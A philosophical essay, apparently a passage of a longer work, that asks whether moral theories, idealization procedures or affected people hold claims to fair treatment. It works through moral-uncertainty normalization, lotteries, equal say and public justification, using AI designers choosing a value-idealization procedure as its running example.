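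The planner's case can illustrate this if we remove the option of the useless road, so that she builds the wide one, and suppose she must also choose a site for a water plant. The east site scores 100 on the people theory and 0 on the wildlife theory. The west site scores 96 and 5. Building no plant scores 0 on both. After rescaling, the west site's total is 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.976, against 0.6 for the east site, so she builds the wide road and the western plant. If the scores for the two decisions add up, this combination is worth 106 on the people theory and 5 on the wildlife theory. A narrow road and an eastern plant would have been better on both theories, at 108 and 10.

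Sepielli also discusses, but does not endorse, a variant that equalizes the best and worst conceivable options instead of the available ones. It would remove the inconsistency, but it cannot apply to theories that have no best or worst conceivable option, including most forms of consequentialism.

Tarsney calls the drawbacks of Lockhart's principle fatal. That makes sense if the principle is meant to help the planner decide well. But if she owed the theories equal treatment, she might have to accept a worse result for the sake of fairness, just as Broome accepts that giving a drug to no one can be perfectly fair. A defender of theories' claims would therefore need to argue that the loss is sometimes worth accepting. Neither Lockhart's critics nor those who later tried to improve on his principle treat the matter this way.

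### Equal say and variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) think Sepielli's charge of arbitrariness can be answered. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, they judge methods of rescaling by a "principle of equal say", which holds that theories with equal credence should, in some sense, have equal influence over the decision. They argue that Lockhart's method violates this principle.

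Their example is Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong, and 99% in a form of utilitarianism that limits value to between ten billion lives of agony and ten billion happy lives. A murderer at the door is looking for her family, and she can save them by lying. If we equalize the best and worst options, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie should then tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

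The absolutist theory gets this much influence because it places almost every option at the top or the bottom of its scale. To correct for this, Cotton-Barratt and his coauthors suggest giving theories the same variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average. If a theory gives n options the scores x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and m is their average, then

variance = [(x₁ − m)² + (x₂ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²] / n.

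The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. To rescale a score, subtract m and divide by the standard deviation.

In a small case with four options, the absolutist theory permits W and X and forbids Y and Z. The graded theory also has a middle level.

| Option | Absolutist theory | Graded theory | Absolutist, rescaled | Graded, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 0 | 1 | −1.41 |
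| X | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | −1 | 1.41 |

Both theories have an average of 5, but the absolutist theory has a variance of 25 and the graded theory has a variance of 12.5. Suppose someone has 40% credence in the absolutist theory and 60% in the graded one. On Lockhart's method, X wins with 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, against 0.6 for Z. If the theories are instead rescaled to have equal variances, Z wins with 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1.41, or about 0.45, against 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 for X.

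Cotton-Barratt and his coauthors would equalize variance across all the decisions a person might face, weighting each by how likely it was from the start. A decision about lying can then count as especially important under a theory on which lying matters greatly. For simplicity, the table uses only one decision.

One of their arguments for variance starts from a theory on which all options are equally good. Such a theory has no influence on a decision, so they measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from uniform. With ordinary geometric distance, this is the square root of the sum of the squared differences from the average, so for a fixed number of options, theories at the same distance have the same variance.

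Other measures of distance lead to other methods, and using the largest single difference gives Lockhart's. In another argument, they ask how much a tiny increase in credence in a theory would improve the decision by that theory's own standard. Rescaling by variance is the only method that makes this improvement the same for every theory. But if we consider only how often the extra credence would change the decision, the argument favors a different method. They tentatively prefer variance because it is the only method that both arguments support.

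Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that equalizing variance does not avoid the problem of dominated choices. His simplest case is against the rule of following whichever theory has the most credence. Equalizing variance one decision at a time gives the same verdicts as this rule when there are only two theories and two options, and neither theory is indifferent between the options.

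Suppose you have 50% credence in each of T1 and T2, and you are about to read a paper that will raise your credence in one of them to 60%. You will then choose between going up and going down. Going down is worth 4 on both theories. Going up is worth 5 on the theory the paper supports and 1 on the other. You would always go up. But if T1 is correct, there is a 60% chance that the paper supports it, so always going up has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on T1 and, by symmetry, on T2, which is less than the 4 you would get by going down.

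The phrase "equal say" suggests that theories have something like voting rights. But Cotton-Barratt and his coauthors consider the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. They suggest that being "unfair" to Kantianism could mean giving it too little credence, which would be a mistake about the evidence.

They defend equal say without claiming that theories can be wronged. Their reason is that if we are very confident in a theory, we should not generally end up doing things that are terrible according to it. They also want to keep people from becoming fanatical. Suppose someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining credence to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If we treat the two theories as agreeing about the value of a life, this person should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

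Cotton-Barratt and his coauthors appeal to fairness only when discussing people. They imagine someone whose preferences are strong enough to decide every collective choice, and suggest that the others, who would lose out, might find this unfair. When one theory dominates another in Sophie's reasoning, the people who lose out are Sophie, who acts against nearly all of her convictions, and her family.

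### Delegates and bargainers

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) give theories something even closer to political representation. They develop Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it.

In their example, Kira is choosing dinner from a menu of pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a theory on which only human welfare matters, which favors the pie. She has 30% in a theory that also counts pigs but not clams, which favors the linguine, and 10% in one that counts all animals, which favors the curry. The remaining 20% is in a view on which eating pork is always wrong but the linguine and the curry are both permissible. With 100 delegates, the four views get 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates.

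The delegates negotiate and then vote, expecting each option's chance of winning to equal its share of the vote. Even the ten delegates who want the curry have some power, since everyone else wants to avoid the lottery results they most dislike. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry, because nobody strongly objects to it. They say proportional chances protect minorities from the "tyranny of the majority".

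Newberry and Ord do not actually hold what sounds like a fair lottery with theories as the claimants. A draw could select an option that almost no delegate supports, so they let the delegates believe a draw will happen and then choose the option with the most votes. They acknowledge that real delegates would eventually notice the deception, but stipulate that imaginary ones do not.

If the ten delegates were people to whom we owed a 10% chance, we would seriously wrong them by promising that chance and then withholding it. Newberry and Ord's method is acceptable only if we owe nothing to the delegates or the theories they represent. The vote for the curry benefits the pigs and clams, not the delegates or their theories.

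Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use the mathematics of bargaining instead of voting. They treat theories as players negotiating over what a person will do. For each option a, let uᵢ(a) be its score on theory i, let dᵢ be the score if negotiations fail, and let pᵢ be the person's credence in the theory. The method selects the option, which may be a lottery, that maximizes the product

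(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × …

This formula can produce a weighted lottery without anyone having a claim. Suppose there are only two options, each theory favors a different one, and failure would give each theory its worst score. Scale the scores so that each theory's favorite is worth 1 and the other option is worth 0. A lottery that gives the first theory's favorite a chance of q is worth q on that theory and 1 − q on the other. With credence p in the first theory, we maximize q^p × (1 − q)^(1 − p), which peaks at q = p. Each theory's favorite therefore gets a chance equal to the person's credence in that theory.

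In a real negotiation, failure would have a definite outcome, and a party can complain about a deal that leaves them worse off than that outcome would. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that talk of theories bargaining is "only metaphorical" and that no fact obviously determines what would happen without an agreement. They would choose whatever starting point gives satisfactory recommendations.

They are also suspicious of the lottery. If someone wants to divide a donation between fighting poverty and helping animals, a suitably weighted coin flip for the whole sum is just as good under the formula as dividing it. They doubt that people who want to divide their money would agree. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of the expected choiceworthiness method.

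Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) use the most literal language of entitlement, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. They imagine Jane, who wants to give away her fortune but is torn between a theory that favors deworming pills for distant children and another that favors local soup kitchens. They think she should divide the money in proportion to her credence in each theory. In their model, each theory has a representative who is "initially entitled" to that theory's share and can spend it or trade with the others.

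Trade matters when theories conflict more directly. Suppose Jane is equally torn between a theory that favors more births and one that favors fewer. If each theory's representative spends half the money, one on fertility treatment and the other on contraception, the effects cancel out and the result is worth 0 on both theories. If they agree to spend everything on malaria nets, the result is worth 3 on both, so under the model, Jane should fund the nets.

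We can test whether these entitlements are claims by asking what happens if Jane changes her mind. Suppose her credence in the theory that favors soup kitchens is 40%, and the night before she donates, she reads an argument that lowers it to 10%. The representative's share shrinks to match, and there is nobody to compensate. Abram's claim on Romeo does not shrink if Romeo comes to think less of Abram.

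Jane may owe something to the children or to her poorer neighbors, but the entitlements assigned to the theories only describe her uncertainty. Kaczmarek and his coauthors introduce these entitlements because they find proportional giving intuitive and want a good compromise between the theories Jane finds plausible.

### Counting procedures

If we still insist that A, B and C have equal claims, whatever philosophers think about moral theories, their chances will depend on how we count procedures. An equal draw gives each of the three a chance of 1/3. Suppose the designers notice that they haven't specified how A breaks ties when it combines people's results, so they replace it with two versions, A1 and A2, that differ only in how they break ties. An equal draw now gives each of the four procedures a chance of 1/4. The two versions of A have a combined chance of 1/2, while B and C have each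 fallen from 1/3 to 1/4.

If k versions of A enter the lottery with B and C, all with equal chances, the chance of drawing a version of A is k/(k + 2). Ten versions would have a chance of 10/12, or about 83%. Yet nothing has happened that should make A's kind of procedure more likely. No one has changed their mind about A, B or C, and ties may never occur. A designer who likes A could raise its chances this way without rigging the draw, which is a form of the gerrymandering that worried Yudkowsky.

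A defender of procedures' claims might accept the result and compare A1 and A2 to twins. Twins each have a claim to a school place, and it would be wrong to halve their chances because they are so alike. But twins are two people however the school describes them, while whether A1 and A2 are two procedures or one procedure with an unimportant detail left open seems to depend on how we choose to describe them.

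Writers on moral uncertainty face the same difficulty with the rule of following the theory in which one has the most credence. Newberry and Ord imagine someone who has 90% credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions, and 10% credence in ethical egoism. Each version of utilitarianism has only 9%, so under this rule the person should follow egoism, despite being 90% sure it is false.

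Gustafsson responds with a principle that he and Olle Torpman proposed earlier, on which two theories are versions of the same one if and only if you are certain that you will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. This principle would count A1 and A2 as separate procedures unless the designers were certain that no tie would ever occur. Gustafsson thinks a bias against theories with many versions may be justified, since arbitrary details make a theory less plausible. That may be a good reason to have less credence in each version of A, but it does not help us count claimants.

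The designers could instead give each family of similar procedures an equal chance. A1 and A2 would then share a chance of 1/3. But A and C are also alike, since neither requires people to deliberate together. If we put them in one family, B's chance rises to 1/2. B's chance can therefore be 1/4, 1/3 or 1/2 depending on how we group the procedures, even though neither B nor anyone's opinion of it changes.

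One reply is that the procedures never had claims and only represent the designers' credences. Suppose the designers have 50% credence in A, 30% in B and 20% in C. If they divide A into two versions with 25% each, their total credence in A is still 50%. Such a division doesn't affect the expected choiceworthiness method when both versions give an option the same score u, since p₁u + p₂u = (p₁ + p₂)u. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that it doesn't affect the product in their method either, because multiplying x^p₁ by x^p₂ gives x^(p₁ + p₂). In Newberry and Ord's parliament, utilitarianism has 90 delegates whether they form one group or ten groups of nine.

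This reply solves the counting problem but gives up the idea that procedures have claims. A scientist who averages the readings of three thermometers weights them equally if she thinks they are equally reliable. If she learns that one is broken, she can ignore it without wronging it. Similarly, credences would support an equal draw among A, B and C only if the designers thought each procedure equally likely to be right. This also assumes that there is a right procedure, which an idealizing subjectivist may doubt.

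The other possibility is that procedures only represent the people who favor them. If 35 of A's 60 supporters choose A1 and 25 choose A2, a draw among people still gives A1 and A2 a combined 60% chance. Procedure D, which no one favors, gets no chance. But an equal draw among A, B and C gives the ten people who favor C the same chance of getting their procedure as the 60 who favor A, which is six times as much chance per supporter. Any claims that could justify this would have to belong to the 100 people, and C's supporters would need stronger claims than A's.

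## Whether people have claims on which procedure is used

We can wrong people, so they can have claims against the AI's designers. But a claim needs a source. Ruth's claim to the drug came from her illness and the hospital's duty to treat its patients, and Abram's claim to 20 came from a loan. The designers have promised nothing to the 30 people who favor B, and it is not obvious that favoring B alone gives those people a claim.

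The designers might owe each of the 100 people protection from harm, the use of the procedure they favor, an equal say in the choice of procedure, or a justification for that choice. Someone with a claim to one of these may have no claim to the others.

### Protection from harm

If the AI uses procedure A, it builds the large dam and floods some people's homes. The residents seem to have a claim against this. The claim could come from their need for somewhere to live or from a right to keep what is theirs, and they would have it even if they had no opinion about idealization.

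The designers only have to keep the homes dry to satisfy this claim. If B's smaller dam floods nobody, B and C satisfy the residents' claims equally well, and A would too if the designers added a rule against flooding homes. The residents' claim against having their homes flooded gives them no claim to the use of any particular procedure.

The residents' claim affects which procedures belong on the list. An equal draw gives the residents a one-in-three chance of losing their homes, and a draw among people raises this to 60%. If the designers owe it to the residents not to flood them, they should amend A or leave it out. Leaving the choice to a lottery does not meet that duty, just as a burglar does not respect a householder by rolling a die before deciding whether to break in.

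But if the river floods the lower town every few years and only a large dam would stop it, people in the lower town would have a claim that C leaves unsatisfied. Broome's theory could apply to the two groups as it does to Ruth and Sam, but the good they compete for would be safety.

The strongest objection is that designers who want to protect people from harm need some view of what is good for those people, which the procedure was supposed to find out. Yudkowsky accepts that 80% of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. When a reader raised this, he still refused to write a list of inalienable rights into the starting procedure, because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. The most he would allow is a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop it. He guesses that the extrapolated people would adopt their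 own bill of rights.

This is a good reason for caution about contested harms, such as a community's loss of a traditional way of life, but it is less convincing about drowning. Designers know that drowning people harms them without needing an idealization procedure, and if a procedure implied otherwise, that would be evidence against it. So claims to protection can rule out some procedures, but they will often leave several that harm nobody in any obvious way.

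### The procedure a person favors

If the 30 people who favor B have a claim to its use, only using B would satisfy that claim. But wanting something does not usually give people a claim to it, as Piller's example of the cook without an onion shows.

A better source of such claims might be people's authority over their own lives. Suppose the AI served only Fred and acted only on his values. Yudkowsky thinks that between friends, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too eager to interfere for others' own good. He does not extend this to very powerful machines. He sees little difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that grants a fatal wish because he insists on it. Still, Fred plausibly has some claim over how an AI works out what he wants.

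The 30 are asking for more than that, because B would idealize the values of all 100 people. A patient may choose her own doctor but not her neighbor's. The strongest objection to such a claim is therefore that it seems to have no basis, and we can test this by looking at why people favor a procedure.

Nadia favors B because she thinks deliberating together at length is the most reliable way to find out what people really value. Victor owns the land upstream where B's smaller dam would go, and he hopes to sell it at a good price.

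If Nadia is right, the designers have a strong reason to use B, because it would serve everyone well, including the people who favor A. If she is wrong, her belief gives them no reason to use it. Either way, they do not owe it to Nadia to use B. An engineer may be right that a bridge needs thicker cables, and the builders ought to listen to her, but they would thicken the cables for the sake of the drivers. A lottery would also be a strange way to respect Nadia's opinion. She wants the designers to get the answer right, and she is not claiming anything for herself that a one-in-three chance could give her a share of.

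An idealizing subjectivist might tell Nadia that there is no independent truth for B to find. That would undermine her reason for favoring B without giving her a claim to have B used.

Victor at least stands to gain from B, but few people owe him a profit on his land. If B would save his home instead, he would have the same claim to protection as the other residents, even if he mistakenly favored A. Favoring B doesn't create a claim in either case.

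### Rawls and Nagel on conceptions of the good

Perhaps the test makes it too easy to dismiss Nadia, since it treats her support for B as an ordinary belief about which method works. Suppose she belongs to a religious community whose members think people can learn what matters only by praying and arguing together. B is then part of her conception of the good, meaning her idea of what makes a life worth living. If the designers must be fair to conceptions of the good, she might have a claim after all.

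John Rawls and Thomas Nagel had a similar disagreement in the 1970s. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, the central question of Rawls's mature theory was what sort of decision procedure would help people resolve disputed claims fairly. His answer was to imagine people choosing principles for society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their wealth, talents or conceptions of the good, but they know that they want what Rawls calls primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, which he thinks are useful to people whatever else they want.

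In *Rawls on Justice* (1973), Nagel objects that this is not equally fair to everyone, because primary goods are more useful for pursuing some conceptions of the good than others. Liberty and income do more for someone who wants to follow his own path than for someone who thinks a good life is possible only in a society that pursues it together. Nagel concludes that the imaginary choice has a built-in liberal, individualistic bias.

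Procedure A has the same feature. It treats all 100 people alike by giving each of them full information and leaving them to reflect alone. But Nadia's community would say that solitary reflection distorts its members' values, while a committed individualist would see nothing wrong with it.

Rawls replied in *Fairness to Goodness* (1975) that we owe fairness to persons and not to conceptions of the good as such. The choice behind the veil is fair because it represents people as free and equal. A just society will suit some ways of life better than others, and some may die out in it. He doubted that we should regret losing a way of life that cannot attract followers under equal freedom.

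If Rawls is right, Nadia cannot complain merely because A makes her community's values less likely to prevail. In *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), he adds that wanting something intensely does not show that others should provide it, just as believing something strongly does not show that it is true. Victor's and Nadia's claims fail for roughly this reason.

Nagel's criticism still has some force. Even if fairness is owed only to persons, someone has to decide what it takes to treat persons as equals, and people's answers will depend partly on their conceptions of the good. Nadia could say that cutting her off from her community before asking what she values does not treat her as an equal. She would be making this complaint on her own behalf, and I think it is reasonable. But it supports a claim that the AI not misrepresent her, and the designers could satisfy that claim without using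 B, by changing A so that people may reflect in company if they wish.

### An equal say

In an election, Nadia's and Victor's votes count equally, and neither has to give a reason. A voter can have a right to a say without having a right to the result she votes for. So perhaps each of the 100 people has a claim to an equal say in which procedure the AI uses.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons for extrapolating everyone's volition, and most of them would apply even if nobody had a claim. He wants to protect humanity and its future, to help people, and to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny. He wants an AI that allows for moral growth, since our descendants may see some ordinary practice of ours the way we see racial segregation. He also wants a way out in case the programmers are wrong about morality, so that people do not spend eternity wishing the programmers had done something else.

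Yudkowsky also gives a reason based on fairness. He writes that the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" and do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He considers the objection that a man called Dennis might think it fair for Dennis to own the world. In reply, he asks readers what general policy they would want him to follow if he deleted their names from any advice they gave him. Even a completely selfish reader could not then recommend herself, and would have no reason to recommend Dennis.

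In a longer version of the argument, Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew building the same machine. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would refuse. The best advice is whatever they would accept from him in return, which is to distrust one's present self and include the whole world in the extrapolation. Yudkowsky says he follows the advice he would give to the terrorists.

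He also wants to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's starting conditions. Arbital illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who each expect their idealized wishes to differ from the other's. Alice can hardly persuade Carol, Dennis and Evelyn that morality requires the AI to follow her idealized wishes and not Bob's. She would have to show them that her wishes are closer to theirs, and then they might as well agree to include everybody. Arbital calls including everybody the obvious Schelling point, an option that people settle on because it stands out to all of them.

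A commenter on the article is not convinced that equal weighting stands out, since a rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence and a traditionalist might propose counting everyone who has ever lived. The commenter adds that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, and so seem poorly suited to keeping them from fighting. If peace were the only aim, it would make more sense to give each person just enough influence to keep them from causing trouble. The case for equality therefore has to rest on something else, such as the view that nobody deserves a larger vote.

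An equal vote inside a procedure does not give people an equal say in which procedure the AI uses. A counts each of the 100 people once, with 55 for the large dam and 45 against. But if the designers choose A over B, none of the 100 takes part in that choice. Yudkowsky admits that deciding to hand decisions to humanity "is still a decision". He hopes that the extrapolated people would replace a poor starting procedure with a better one, though he allows that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones. If nobody deserves a larger vote, it would be odd to apply that principle only after the designers have chosen the procedure.

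To satisfy the claim, the designers would have to give the 100 people equal influence over the choice, for instance one vote each. Their influence can be equal even if B loses. The claim also doesn't require the designers to build the AI. Yudkowsky says the programmers may not steer a running AI toward the results they prefer, but may switch it off at any point before they set it irrevocably in motion. Switching it off would treat all 100 people alike.

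The strongest objection is that an equal say may be unfair when some people have more at stake. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, start from the principle that a person should have a say in a decision if and only if it affects her interests. They base this on autonomy, the idea that people should be authors of their own lives, or at least co-authors where decisions are collective. They conclude that a person's vote should count in proportion to how much the decision affects her.

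In Angell and Huseby's example, three people vote on three proposals. Each person supports one proposal, which matters enormously to them, and opposes the other two, which matter a little to them. With equal votes, all three proposals lose by two to one. If votes are proportional to stakes, and each supporter's stake is greater than the opponents' stakes combined, all three pass and everyone has more control over what matters most to them. They agree with Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that "one person, one vote" is appealing mainly where people's stakes are roughly equal.

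Angell and Huseby argue that the strength of an interest does not depend on how much money is involved, in reply to the worry that weighting votes by people's stakes would give more votes to the rich, who have property everywhere. A small group that would lose a site central to its way of life could have more at stake than a billionaire with an investment. Angell and Huseby also think autonomy matters more for people who have little of it.

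If the 100 people were voting only on the dam, this would be a strong case for giving the residents more votes. But the AI will use the procedure for many decisions, most of which nobody can foresee. A family that loses its home under A might do well from A in other matters. Proportional votes would therefore be about equal, unless some people can expect the choice of procedure to affect them more overall. But the exceptions could be important. For example, a small minority might expect to lose A's majority count on nearly everything it cares about.

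Someone might also object that experts should choose the procedure. Baum and Steingrüber (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare letting affected people decide what constraints an AI should follow with deferring to experts on moral questions. They conclude that democratic procedures are harder to defend than people usually assume and that neither approach is adequate alone. They recommend that AI developers combine expert judgment with public participation and institutional safeguards.

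Yudkowsky opposes giving wiser people more weight. Someone would have to define wisdom, and he calls it "taking over the world by proxy" if the programmers do. His objection applies directly to procedure C, because somebody has to choose its advisers.

A different reply is that people's claim to a say does not depend on how well they would use it. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman prefer to justify public control of AI by people's relations to one another rather than by the quality of the decisions. Relational justifications typically hold that there is something wrong with some people simply ruling over others, even when they rule well. If this is right, experts who would reliably choose the best procedure would still owe the 100 people a say. That claim need not outweigh everything else. If the wrong procedure would be a disaster, Broome's theory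 allows the designers to put the good outcome before fairness.

### A justification

The designers might owe each person a reason she could accept for their choice, rather than a vote. Of the four ideas, recent work on AI alignment has developed this one the most.

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) ask what goals or values people should encode in AI systems. They consider the proposals that an AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They think neither gives enough guidance for an AI deployed in many settings among many parties. They also think the usual defenses of both ignore the need to justify an AI's behavior to the people it affects, who may have very different beliefs about value. In their view, developers should instead align AI with principles that result from fair processes.

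The subtitle of their paper describes alignment as "the fair treatment of claims". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives more detail about what this could involve. It covers developers and society as well as the assistant and its user, and suggests that principles could settle how far each party's claims extend. These principles should come from fair public deliberation and have people's active endorsement, and they may vary with local customs and the activity. An AI that did exactly what its user intended could therefore still be misaligned if it placed a burden on others that nobody could justify to them.

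These writers want the justification to be public. Gabriel argues in an earlier essay that when AI becomes part of institutions to which norms of equality apply, it must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst off.

These claims are all on how an AI behaves and on the principles it follows. Gabriel and Keeling do not discuss lotteries among idealization procedures. The talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* brings their approach closer to Broome's. The speaker considers stakeholders who disagree fundamentally about values and have claims of different strengths, and uses Broome's theory to argue that a fair procedure must respect those claims in proportion to their strength. But the speaker assumes that the stakeholders have claims.

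In our example, the claim to a justification would require the designers to give the ten people who favor C a reason for using A that does not simply assume A's results are right. The designers might point out that everyone can check how A works, or that advisers would have too much power under C. Merely announcing the choice would not satisfy the claim. Predicting that everyone will approve of A once A has idealized them would not help either, because that approval would be worthless for the same reason as the approval of brainwashed people.

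The strongest objection is that the designers cannot say whose acceptance counts without first choosing a procedure. If they must justify the choice to people as they are now, someone badly misinformed could reject a good reason. If they must justify it to people as they would be with better information and more thought, they must first choose an idealization procedure.

Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, show how demanding the standard is even without idealization. They examine crowdsourcing, training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and giving an AI a written list of principles. They argue that where people reasonably disagree about morality, none of these methods provides enough evidence for controversial outputs or makes them politically legitimate.

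The designers could avoid some of the circularity by offering reasons that people can assess now. Anyone can ask whether a procedure lets them correct its mistakes about them, or whether its results are reversible, without knowing what their idealized self would say. Such reasons will not always single out one procedure, but the residents of the valley would have a legitimate complaint if the designers refused to discuss the choice with them.

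This claim also differs from a claim to a drug because satisfying it for one person leaves no less for anyone else. The designers can explain themselves to all 100 people. If they explain themselves only to A's supporters, they treat equal claims unequally, and they can remedy this by explaining themselves to the others too.

### Vong's benefit claims and procedural claims

So far, we have treated a claim to a good and a claim to fair treatment in distributing it as alternatives. The philosopher Gerard Vong thinks that one person can have both. His distinction comes from a problem about repeated lotteries. Le Blevennec (2023) explains the problem while replying to him in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*.

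Two sailors, Ines and Jack, fall overboard, and the ship has only one buoy. The captain holds a lottery and Jack wins. Before the captain can throw the buoy, Kofi and Lena fall in too. On Vong's interpretation of Broome, Ines has already had her chance, so her claim has received surrogate satisfaction and the captain holds a new lottery among only Jack, Kofi and Lena. Ines and Jack then each have an overall chance of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, while Kofi and Lena each have 1/3 merely because they fell in later.

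Vong's solution distinguishes two claims. A benefit claim is a claim to the good itself, and only receiving the good satisfies it. A procedural claim is a claim "not to be treated inappropriately", and a lottery with fair chances satisfies it. Ines lost a fair lottery, so the captain satisfied her procedural claim, but she still has a benefit claim to rescue. Once there are four sailors in the water, the first lottery is no longer fair to all of them. Vong would ignore its result and give each sailor a 1/4 chance.

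Broome objected that this is unfair to Jack, whose win then counts for nothing. If people kept falling in, Jack could win every lottery except the last and drown.

Vong argues that winning a lottery gives nobody a special claim to what they won. Suppose Jack wins a defective buoy that would make his rescue much more stressful. The captain then finds a good buoy, throws it to Jack and gives the defective one to Ines. It would be absurd for Jack to complain that he did not get the buoy he won. Vong concludes that Jack had a claim only to being saved.

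Le Blevennec thinks Jack does have a claim to the defective buoy but no reason to press it, since he is better off without it. She reverses the case so that Jack wins the good buoy, but the captain gives it to Ines and gives Jack the defective one. Jack now seems entitled to ask why he did not get the buoy he won. She accepts the awkward consequence that if the buoys differ only in color and Jack wins the red one, he has a claim to it, though a trivial one.

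She therefore supports a weighted lottery that Broome suggested to Vong. The winner of each round takes over the chances the losers would have had in the next round.

| Sailor | Broome, on Vong's interpretation | Vong | Le Blevennec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, who lost the first lottery | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Jack, who won it | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Kofi and Lena, each | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The table gives each sailor's chance in the second lottery. On Le Blevennec's version, Jack's overall chance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Ines had the same prospects before the first lottery, so all four sailors have equal chances overall and Jack's win still counts.

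Her proposal seems better than starting again, though it leaves Ines with no chance once Kofi and Lena are in the water. Le Blevennec thinks Ines has no legitimate complaint, because the process was fair and gave her the same overall chance as everyone else. On Piller's interpretation of Broome, losing a lottery does not even partly satisfy the loser's claim, so Broome need not say that Ines has lost her claim to rescue.

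The same problem could arise for the AI's designers. Suppose they hold a draw among the 100 people, and Nadia, who favors B, wins. Before they start the AI, they realize that it will also act on behalf of 100 people in the next valley. Vong would have them hold a new draw that gives each of the 200 people a 1/200 chance. Le Blevennec would give Nadia a 1/2 chance and each newcomer a 1/200 chance. If only Nadia and the newcomers took part, with equal odds, each newcomer would have a 1/101 chance, while each of the original 100 would have had an overall chance of 1/100 × 1/101 = 1/10,100.

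But this assumes that the people in the draw have benefit claims. The sailors are owed a chance of the buoy because each has a claim to rescue. A passenger who is safe on deck and wants the buoy as a souvenir has no complaint if the captain leaves her out of the lottery. If favoring B gives Nadia no claim to its use, she is in the passenger's position, and she cannot demand a chance of B as a way of respecting such a claim.

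She might still have a different procedural claim, to an equal say. She would have this claim because she is one of the people on whose behalf the AI acts, whichever procedure she favored. Philosophers disagree about whether Broome's theory can accommodate a claim to fair treatment, and Patrick Tomlin doubts that it can.

### Which people count

The 100 people in our example are on the AI's list because the designers put them there. Someone downstream who is not on the list could also lose her home. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, uses "shareholders" for the users, designers and companies on whose behalf an AI acts, and "stakeholders" for those it affects. An AI can serve one group at the expense of the other. The downstream resident has the same claim to protection from harm as anyone on the list, and if people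 are owed a say in whatever affects them, she should have a say too.

Most people have no view about value-idealization procedures. If people had a claim only to the procedure they favor, most would have no claim, yet lacking a view seems a poor reason to ignore them. If they instead have a claim to a say in the choice, they have it whether or not they use it, just as citizens who don't vote still have the right to. The designers may also have to explain the options, since a say is of little use to someone who can't tell the procedures apart.

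Young children and uncontacted tribes cannot be asked which procedure they prefer. Arbital includes them in the extrapolation because ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring powerless dead ones, and because these people will live in the future that the AI shapes. Two further reasons are that their relatives might take offense if they were left out, and that including every living person keeps the boundary simple. These last two reasons concern other people's feelings and convenience, so they do not show that we owe anything to the children themselves.

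Extrapolating an infant's wishes would not necessarily respect the infant. Yudkowsky worries that a literal extrapolation of a six-month-old's mind might never lead to a human adult, because the idea that babies should grow up belongs to their parents, not the babies. An infant plausibly has a claim to care and protection, which someone else must assert, as Feinberg's expert representatives do. Having that claim is quite different from having an opinion that the AI must count.

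Arbital's reasons for leaving out the dead and animals are more about politics than about claims. It would leave the dead out of the starting procedure partly because someone like the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". It would also leave out nonhuman mammals, which neither sponsor the project nor get angry at people who try to take over the world. Living people could later decide to include either group.

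Arbital also argues against extrapolating animals because we might be wrong about their moral importance and their extrapolated preferences might be very strange. It suggests that even a small minority that strongly wants to protect animals should be able to, since few other people would care much about hurting them. But a cow's protection would then depend on somebody else's vote. If Feinberg is right that a cat can have a right to money left in trust for it, animals could have claims against harm without having claims to a say. The designers should then respect those claims even if no human voter raises them.

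Claims by future people face what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose the designers choose A, and over the next century its policies change where people live and whom they marry. Almost nobody born late in that century would have existed if the designers had chosen B, so someone born then cannot say that A made her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The problem does not rule out claims that involve no such comparison. Whoever is alive in a hundred years will need drinkable water, and Feinberg thought we can protect future people's interests now without knowing who they will be.

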